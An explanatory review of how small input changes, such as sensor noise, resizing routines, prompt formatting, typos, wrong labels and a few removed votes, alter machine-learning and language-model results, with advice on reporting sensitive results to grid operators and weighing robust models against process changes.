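Software can introduce input errors even when every sensor is perfect. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how models perform when the system running them prepares inputs slightly differently from the one used in training. The image classifier ResNet-50 was 76.6% accurate when the software shrank photographs with the same routine as in training. With a cruder routine, which copies the nearest pixel instead of blending several, accuracy fell to 72.2%. Even a routine with the same name in another software library lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

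The fall to 72.2% comes from one of the worse pairings. In the main benchmark, where ResNet-50 had been trained with a different library, changing the resizing routine lowered accuracy by 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at most. Small networks lost more, and one designed for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points in the worst case. Several differences together lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points. For language models, the researchers tested only lower numerical precision, which reduced scores by less than half a point.

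A given resizing routine alters every image in the same way, so a test with random noise can easily miss the effect. The noise is not worst-case either, because nobody chose it to do harm. Adversarial training made the losses larger for most of the differences tested. Choosing a resizing routine at random during training worked much better, keeping accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six routines. A team that controls both systems can avoid the problem by using the same routine in both.

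The same thing could happen in a control room if the archive fills gaps by drawing a straight line between two readings, while the live feed repeats the last reading until a new one arrives. A model trained on the archive would then receive a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

### How well the tests match real operation

Apart from *SysNoise*, which used real photographs and software, all six of the studies that tested grids or devices used simulated or constructed data for these tests. The *GENCO* study had a year of data from Hydro-Québec, but the utility's state estimator had already processed them, so they don't show the meters' raw errors. Most of the grids were also small. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Electricity Markets* (Ferrando, Pagnier and colleagues, 2023), which used an 1,814-bus model of the New York grid, repeats an earlier complaint that most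 published case studies use "small academic test systems".

The noise in these studies is only roughly realistic. Errors of 1% or 2% are reasonable round figures for grid meters, but none of the studies reports taking its noise from the calibration records of particular instruments. Apart from the outliers, *GENCO*'s errors were independent from one reading to the next, so the mild results may be too optimistic for a grid whose meters share a fault.

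Although the sharp falls under attack are good evidence that small harmful changes exist, they are a poor guide to what a faulty meter would do. A more useful finding for ordinary noise is that the damage varied widely between models given the same noisy data. Voltage errors rose by 14% to 151% in the PMU tests, and the two insulin monitors lost 9% and 37% of their F1. These differences could not have been predicted from accuracy on clean data alone, because the more accurate insulin monitor was the more fragile one, while the most accurate PMU method was the least fragile.

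A utility can supply some of the missing evidence itself, because it already has raw meter readings and the state estimator's corrected values for the same hours. Running a model on both would show how often real errors change the model's warnings, without anyone having to guess what the noise looks like.

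## Small changes to language-model prompts and to test data

The text given to a language model can contain small errors such as typing mistakes, stray spaces and odd wording. Test designers add more variation when they choose how to lay out a question. These differences rarely change the right answer, but in early measurements they could change the model's score enormously.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models and more examples did not remove the effect. How well a format suited one model only weakly predicted how well it suited another, so comparing models in one arbitrary format partly measures which model the format happens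 to suit. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between examples.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, turned school maths problems into templates, then swapped in new numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Models did worse with new numbers and much worse with the extra clause. According to The Decoder, the researchers concluded that even OpenAI's o1 mimicked patterns instead of using real logic.

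Later work weakens the second result. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest on 2026 models, found that the drop shrank drastically without the questions in which the added clause might matter. In an invented example of such a question, a shop sells 40 lamps on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, customers return 5 of them, and the model is asked how many the shop sold. The expected answer is 70, but 65 is also reasonable.

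### Typing errors and paraphrases in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They introduced word-level errors such as typos and split words, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. These are the points of accuracy that some of the models lost to the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

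| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding greatly lowered the small Llama model's score and barely changed the scores of the two commercial models, but word-level errors lowered every model's score by several points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. Writing out its reasoning helped Opus 4.5 only slightly, though, reducing its average loss across three kinds of word-level error from 2.8 points to 2.4.

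A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes minor reorderings, since one swap between neighbouring models counts as a new ranking. With extra spaces around punctuation or split words, the average rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9, roughly what two such swaps would give. With quotation marks or new lines as padding, it was about 0.65, which indicates a substantial reordering.

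Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\operatorname{var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts}}Y\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{questions}}\big(\operatorname{var}_{\text{prompts}}Y\big)}_{\text{the same question flips}}$$

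A hypothetical model answers 100 questions in ten forms each. It is always right on 70, always wrong on 20, and right half the time on the other ten. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the variance between forms of the same question is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so changes to the prompt account for 13%. In *Brittlebench* the share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had repeated the same prompt.

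### Patients' messages to medical models

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4, messages from patients and nine altered versions of each, with changes such as added typos or a more colourful tone. They checked whether the advice changed, and subtracted the changes that appeared when the models answered the original message a second time.

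Typos changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home in an extra 7.0% of cases, and colourful language changed it in an extra 12.9%. Overall accuracy did not change, but certain errors became more common. With colourful language, the models wrongly advised patients to manage at home 5.9 points more often. The paper's 7% average counts changes in both directions. The shift towards home care averaged 4.6 points, and for typos it was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* nevertheless reported that all nine alterations increased suggestions to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent.

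*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compared five models with ten physicians, found that the models tended instead to recommend too much care. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its agreement fell by 10.1 points when patients used colourful language. The follow-up did not test typos.

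A colourful rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, DeepSeek-R1-32B still lost 14.2 points and Qwen2.5-32B 13.0, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 and MedGemma-27B 1.3. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, but this is little evidence of how steady they are, because the researchers had already dropped the cases in which the majority view changed.

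People are sometimes less consistent than models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 36 medical students. The students changed their decisions less than the models did when the patient's gender or style changed, but more when GPT-4 had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. Some of those changed decisions may have been sensible, since a summary can leave out something important.

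### When the scoring rule creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. They scored the models in two ways.

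The older way of scoring answers is rigid. For multiple-choice questions, the scorer compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer, without using a written reply. For written answers, the scorer extracts a string from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The alternative is to have a second language model, here Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the reply means the same as the right answer.

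On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The lowest figure is no better than guessing. It is hard to believe that a model capable of 90% forgot its science because of the layout, and the judge's scores suggest that it didn't. They averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The paper also gives their range as 17 points, which can't be right, since a range that wide over 12 templates needs a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

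Rankings became steadier too. The middle columns give the average rank correlation between templates, with the same models under both scoring methods. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model as judge | Questions with the same mark on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
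| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH row supports the argument because its rigid scorer simplifies expressions before comparing them, so it accepts right answers written in an unusual form. For ARC-Challenge, the paper's headline correlation of 0.95 is less useful than the 0.92 in the table because it includes three commercial models that are missing from the rigid scores.

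The claim has limits even on these benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking of the four open models still varied considerably under the judge. The last column also shows that a steady average can hide many changed answers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out, but 14% of the sampled questions were right with some templates and wrong with others. The models ran with most randomness in their replies turned off, so the templates probably caused most of those changes.

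A team choosing a model by its average score can reasonably conclude that prompt wording hardly matters, but a clinic whose patients each ask once should conclude the opposite.

Hua and colleagues did not test typos, tone or irrelevant clauses, so their result can't be used to dismiss the other findings. *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrases had little effect, lowering most models' scores by about a point or less, with GPT-5 as the exception. Its word-level errors lowered scores far more. Some of that drop could still come from scoring, because the test required the letter of an option and a muddled prompt may produce a reply without a clear letter. That explanation doesn't work for the 2025 medical study, where a language model read each reply and recorded the advice. Any mistakes it made would also have affected the repeated answers to the original messages, which the researchers subtracted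 as a baseline.

So rigid scoring probably explains much of the reported sensitivity to formats and paraphrases, especially the swings of tens of points. The evidence that typos and tone matter is stronger, though it comes mostly from models that newer ones have replaced.

### Wrong labels in the test data

A few wrong answers in the key can also change a ranking, even when the prompts and replies stay the same. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.3% of the labels in the test sets they examined were wrong. According to Budach and colleagues, they also found that a small increase in the share of wrong labels could change which model a benchmark favoured. The errors favoured a more complex model when a smaller one might have been good enough with correct labels.

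A few wrong labels in the test data can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical yes-or-no test with 1,000 cases, only model A agrees with the answer key on 60 cases, and only model B agrees with it on 55, so A leads by five. If the key is wrong on three of A's 60 cases, correcting it moves those three points to B, which then leads by 58 to 57.

At Northcutt's average rate, the test would have 33 wrong labels. If these were spread evenly, they would help both models about equally and probably leave the ranking unchanged. But if the training labels contain the same mistakes, a complex model has more capacity to learn them and then scores points for repeating them.

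### Finding the few votes that decide a ranking

In 2020, Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed a more general test, which looks for the smallest set of data points whose removal would change a conclusion. Trying every set is impractical because a data set of 57,477 votes contains 1.65 billion pairs and far more sets of three.

Their method uses an approximation. Let $\varphi$ be the quantity behind the conclusion, such as A's lead over B. Give every data point a weight of 1, and let $\psi_n$ be the rate at which $\varphi$ changes as the weight of point $n$ changes. Removing a set $S$ then changes the lead to roughly

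$$\varphi-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n$$

The analyst sorts the points by $\psi_n$, removes those that support the lead most, and recalculates the lead without them. This recalculation is exact, so any reversal the method finds is real. The method can miss other reversals, because the approximation may pick the wrong points.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

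$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Removing two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, such an upset pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

Other rankings needed larger removals to change the leader:

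| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench compares six models on 80 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions make it more robust. The expert judges can't be the whole reason, because the ranking was also fairly robust when a language model did the judging. Robustness also depends on the score gap between the top two models, and on Chatbot Arena those were two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores.

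### Is the worst possible removal a fair test?

If a website lost two votes at random, the chance of losing exactly the two that matter would be one in 1.65 billion. Random noise differs from worst-case noise in the same way. A critic could add that ordinary confidence intervals already show readers when a result is nearly tied.

Huang and colleagues, following Broderick, treat this kind of fragility as a sign that the signal is weak compared with the noise, not as a prediction that data will be lost. A confidence interval can miss this weakness because it narrows as data accumulate, even if each data point remains just as noisy.

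Suppose that A beats B by an average of 0.05 units per case, and that the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.01, so A's lead is five standard errors from zero, well past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But removing the 2% of cases that favour A most would erase the lead. The same is true with a million cases, even though the lead is then 50 standard errors from zero.

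Whether that matters depends on what the 2% are. If they are ordinary cases, A really is slightly better on average, but if they all come from one faulty meter or one careless voter, the conclusion rests on cases that should not count. For the two GPT-4 versions, the objection seems largely right, and a reader should treat them as tied. The test is more useful when a lead looks secure. Huang and colleagues found arenas where even a ranking based on confidence intervals put one model alone at the top, and removing a small share of the votes changed that.

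### Checks before trusting a comparison

A team comparing language models should write several paraphrases of each prompt, add some with typing errors copied from real users, and give every model the same set. It should also repeat the original prompt to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Along with the average score, the team should report the worst score and the share of questions on which the answer changed. If the team plans to use only one prompt, a high-scoring one is a reasonable choice. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found, across 132,000 variations, that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since a prompt that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary.

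Scoring the saved replies with a second method takes little extra work. People should read a sample of the replies on which the two methods disagree, because a language model used as a judge can make mistakes too.

A label audit should start with the cases that only one of two models got right, since only those affect which model leads. The people checking the labels should not know which model gave which answer, or they may correct only the labels that lower their preferred model's score. They should also check a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

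Huang and colleagues ran a removal test on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. A team should inspect the cases the test identifies rather than delete them, because deleting inconvenient cases would let the team choose its own winner. If removing ten cases would change the leader and the audit suggests that about 30 labels are wrong, the team should not name a winner until it has checked those ten.

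## Reporting a sensitive result to the people who run the system

An analyst can run every test described so far and still produce nothing a control room can use. This has happened more than once at PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes software that looked for anomalies in demand at individual points on the grid. Staff could watch anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area, but the software gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM dropped the project.

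A tool for spotting unusual bids in one of PJM's markets had the same problem. Unusual bids are not necessarily dishonest, and PJM had no procedure for following them up. In a third project, a model forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids exceptionally well at some connections. PJM ended that project too, because it had no dedicated staff to maintain the model. An accuracy score would not have revealed any of these problems.

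### What grid operators ask for

Walter and colleagues recommend deciding at the start what the results are for and whether the company can act on them. They also want to know when to stop trusting a model, which is hard to tell because performance can decline gradually. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average, so new data suddenly differed from the earlier years a model had been trained on. Alarms can help only if someone has time to respond.

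PJM also expects its operators to check what a model recommends. During a storm in 2022, with 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service, it told a utility to cut off some customers in advance to prevent cascading failures. PJM's usual tools deal with one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time. Researchers later designed a method that handles several together and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. Anyone reporting on such a tool should therefore explain what the operator needs to check and how long that takes.

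ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning for forecasts. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that forecasts the charge left in the state's batteries and another that forecasts the demand of large customers that can vary their use. Both tools average the forecasts of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the tools to analyse problems in the market, and the forecasts do not control any equipment.

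When ERCOT investigated anomalies in market prices, it traced most of them to wrong data entering the software that dispatches power stations. Some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner, and considers better data a top priority. It also says machine learning has been adopted slowly partly because a model's answers are hard to explain to experts who are used to relying on their own judgement.

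The most international evidence comes from an older survey, reported in CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2022 and early 2023, a working group of CIGRE, an association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people from 26 countries, including 58 from system operators. The group warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how a model's decisions affect operations.

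A common format for reports may be coming. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the research institute EPRI plans to produce templates for documenting the risks of an AI system and an open-source assessment toolkit. The initiative has more than 25 founding members, including NERC and PJM.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A tool that warns of overloads probably qualifies and a price forecast probably does not, but a demand forecast that engineers use to keep the grid secure is harder to classify.

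Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it sets no minimum score. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to give the accuracy and robustness found in testing, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. Neither article expressly requires the provider to show whether another defensible metric would have led to a different conclusion, so a deployer has to ask for that information.

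These duties were due to apply to grid uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including electricity supply, and the later one is for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

American utilities have less guidance. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) found that, as of August, no state utility commission had specifically addressed the use of AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination of it. NERC's reliability standards still apply to a company that uses AI, but it is unclear whether a violation caused by a model would lead to the same enforcement as one caused by a person.

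### Two detectors and the cost of a false alarm

Suppose a utility wants early warning of transformer faults. It has about ten a year, and each one it misses costs €50,000. In a test on a year of clean data, detector A misses one fault and raises 200 false alarms, while detector B misses three and raises 20. The analyst does not know what a false alarm costs, because that depends on how the utility responds to it.

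The analyst can still calculate the cost at which the better choice changes. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, $m$ the number of misses and $f$ the number of false alarms. A is cheaper as long as a false alarm costs less than

$$c^*=\frac{M\,(m_B-m_A)}{f_A-f_B}=\frac{50{,}000\times2}{180}\approx €556$$

The analyst then repeats the test with errors like those in the utility's sensor records. A's false alarms double to 400, and B's results stay the same. The limit falls to 100,000/380, or about €263.

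If the utility's engineers respond to an alarm by checking a second sensor, a false alarm might cost €100, and A is the better choice. If they send a crew, it might cost €1,000, and B is better. At €400, A does better on the clean test but B does better on the noisy one, so the utility should choose B. The engineers only need to know whether a false alarm costs more or less than €263.

They also need to compare both detectors with doing nothing new. Suppose that routine inspections already catch six of the ten faults without false alarms. These are the yearly costs at the site's noise level:

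| Cost of a false alarm | Inspections only | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €200,000 | €90,000 | €152,000 |
| €1,000 | €200,000 | €450,000 | €170,000 |
| €3,000 | €200,000 | €1,250,000 | €210,000 |

B costs less than inspections alone whenever a false alarm costs less than €2,500, so it is a fairly safe choice for a utility that knows only roughly what a false alarm costs. A could save or lose much more.

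The number of misses is the weakest part of this calculation, because A's advantage comes from only two faults and another year could easily turn out differently. If A missed two faults instead of one, its limit at the site's noise level would fall from €263 to €132, and if it missed three, A would never be cheaper. The report should give these figures too, because the €263 limit looks precise but is based on little data.

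The formula also assumes that people respond to every alarm. With 400 false alarms and nine real ones, only about 2% of A's alarms are real, so engineers may start to dismiss A's alarms. If they dismissed 22% of them at random, A would catch no more faults than B and would still cause many more wasted checks.

### What to put in the report

The engineers should be able to find everything they need for the decision on one page. For the invented detectors, it could look like this:

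| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether to investigate a transformer today |
| Formalisations tried | False alarms at €100, €400 and €1,000; clean readings and readings with the site's noise |
| Conclusion under each | €100: A on both. €400: A on clean readings, B on noisy ones. €1,000: B on both |
| Choice that reverses it | The cost of a false alarm, with a limit of €263 at the site's noise level |
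| Accuracy at the site's noise level | A catches 9 of 10 faults with 400 false alarms; B catches 7 of 10 with 20 |
| When to ignore the detector | A sensor has failed; the transformer is of a type missing from the training data; false alarms reach the weekly limit |

The first row should name an action and a deadline. PJM's storm anomalies would have failed at this row, before anyone spent time on a dashboard.

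The next three rows should list the result for each option instead of a single share of versions. For a large multiverse analysis, the page should show the few decisions that change the conclusion, and the rest should go in an appendix.

The noise figure should come from the site's own instruments, using the noise test described earlier. A supplier who has tested a detector only at another plant can't provide this figure, but could provide the whole curve of accuracy against noise. The utility could then read off the value for its own sensors.

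People often leave out the last row or fill it with something vague like "use with caution". An operator needs conditions that software or a person on shift can check, such as the weekly limit on false alarms. At the site's noise level, detector A raises about eight false alarms a week. If false alarms were independent, 16 or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in three years, so that would be a reasonable point to stop using A and look for the cause. In practice, alarms tend to cluster on hot or stormy days, so the utility would probably need a higher limit for those.

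### Checking operators' beliefs against the data

Operators often have their own ideas about when a model will fail, and an analyst should collect them. Some may be wrong, but the analyst can test them. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for a remotely operated machine that buries the power cables of offshore wind farms. The machine loosens the seabed with water jets, and a guide at the back pushes the cable down. If the force gets too high, the guide retracts to protect the cable. The cable may then lie too shallow, and the crew may have to make a costly second pass.

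Four experts gave seven beliefs about what causes sudden peaks in the load on the guide. Scaramuzza and Tamburri turned each belief that they could test into an input to a simple logistic regression, then checked whether its effect had the expected direction on one cable after another. For the 42 cables of the Kaskasi II wind farm, they found:

| Belief about what makes peaks more likely | Result |
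|---|---|
| Pushing the cable deeper | Confirmed |
| Unsteady load on the guide | Confirmed, but less consistent |
| Speeding up | No consistent effect |
| Denser or stickier soil | Effect varied between cables |
| Steering, raising the jets, boulders | Not testable, because the conditions did not occur |

The first two results also held on 11 cables at South Fork Wind, where the soil was harder. Boulders alone had no consistent effect there, but boulders in denser soil did. The apparent protective effect of one very dense layer against peaks proved to be a spurious correlation when Scaramuzza and Tamburri looked at the cable concerned. Acting on it could have been dangerous. They caught it because each input in their model had a single visible weight, which is a good argument for using a simple model in this kind of work.

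They describe the belief about speed as refuted, which is too strong. As they acknowledge, crews tend to speed up only when conditions are good, and may adjust the water pressure first. Higher speed could therefore cause peaks without correlating with them in the records. An overload archive has the same problem when engineers have acted to prevent overloads. It is fair to tell the crew that the data do not support their belief, but not that they can safely go faster.

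The model predicted peaks up to three minutes ahead, with an AUROC of 0.84. With the confirmed beliefs as inputs, it raised about half as many false alarms as a version without them, while catching the same share of peaks. These figures depend on the definition of a peak, for which there is no industry standard. Scaramuzza and Tamburri chose their definition partly by trial and error, and they say another could change which events count as peaks.

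They also estimate that the model's speed recommendations would cut non-productive time by 11%. The estimate comes from replaying the recommendations against old records, not from a live trial. Those records cover only the speeds the crews chose, so they can't show how the load would have behaved at the recommended ones. The figure is a good reason to run a trial, but the company shouldn't budget for the saving yet.

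### Withhold it, run it silently, use it as advice or harden it

A utility with a sensitive result has the option of withholding the model, but this can lose money. If a false alarm costs €100, the transformer utility would lose €110,000 a year by relying on inspections instead of A. Withholding makes sense when no available model beats existing practice at any plausible cost, or when nobody has the time to maintain one.

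Running the model silently beside existing practice takes little extra work and tests the model on the site's real noise. It measures false alarms quickly, since within a month A would have raised about 33 and B one or two. Misses take far longer to measure, because the utility has only ten faults a year. If A catches 90% of faults and B 70%, and their misses are independent, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 30 faults, or three years. Replaying archived faults from similar transformers could shorten the wait.

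If the model is useful but sometimes unreliable, the utility can treat its output as advice and fall back on existing practice when one of the conditions in the report's last row applies. This is probably the right choice for most grid models at present, and it fits PJM's insistence on operator verification. It works only if control room staff keep up the old skills, which includes doing their own inspections.

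The utility could also harden the model, for example by training it with noise. Suppose this cuts A's false alarms at the site's noise level from 400 to 220 but makes it miss a second fault. The hardened version is then never the cheapest option, because the original A is cheapest while a false alarm costs less than €263, and B is cheapest above that.

Changing the procedure might help more. The software could check each of A's alarms against a second sensor before anyone sees it. If this removed 350 of the 400 false alarms without removing any real ones, A would cost less than B or inspections alone whenever a false alarm costs less than €3,000, not counting the price of the sensors. But if both sensors share a fault, the second one will confirm false alarms instead of removing them.

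### When changing the process is cheaper than a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a similar case about deliberate attacks. Robust models cost far more to train, from 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation by their account, and they are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ now be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust one does as well on attacked inputs as on others. Ignoring training costs, the two models then cost the same when

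$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on ordinary ones. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. With a 95% accurate model and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a drop of less than one percentage point.

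That result depends heavily on the costs being equal. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points under the same formula. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example between a fraudster who moves a loan abroad and an honest borrower who would have repaid one.

Their alternative is to make attacks harder or less useful by changing the process around the model. A company can restrict who may submit inputs, add hand-written rules, retrain often enough that an attack stops working, and check a random sample of predictions by hand. The random sample also gives an estimate of $p$. If 300 randomly chosen inputs contain no attack, $p$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. On a grid, this estimate would be falsely reassuring if an attacker waited for the few hours when a wrong answer does the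 most harm.

Raff and colleagues looked at eight cases that others had described as practical or real-world examples. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a facial-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been safer. But for an antivirus program that attackers could buy and study at home, they think a robust model was one of the only workable defences.

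The evidence for their general claim is weaker than these examples suggest. They relied on their own judgement to assign a probability and cost to each type of attack, and a list of known cases can't include an attack that nobody noticed. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies improve their other defences, so they advise keeping robustness in long-term plans.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other high-value targets, and for companies whose models many customers build on. A large grid operator should probably consider itself one of these exceptions, because a hostile state might well want to cause a blackout. Even so, they would have it start by listing its models and the plausible attacks on each, then harden the models at highest risk and change its procedures at the same time.

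Ordinary sensor noise is easier to deal with because the utility doesn't have to guess how often it occurs. It can use the noise level in its own records to test the normal model, the hardened model, and the normal model with a second sensor, then report the three results together.
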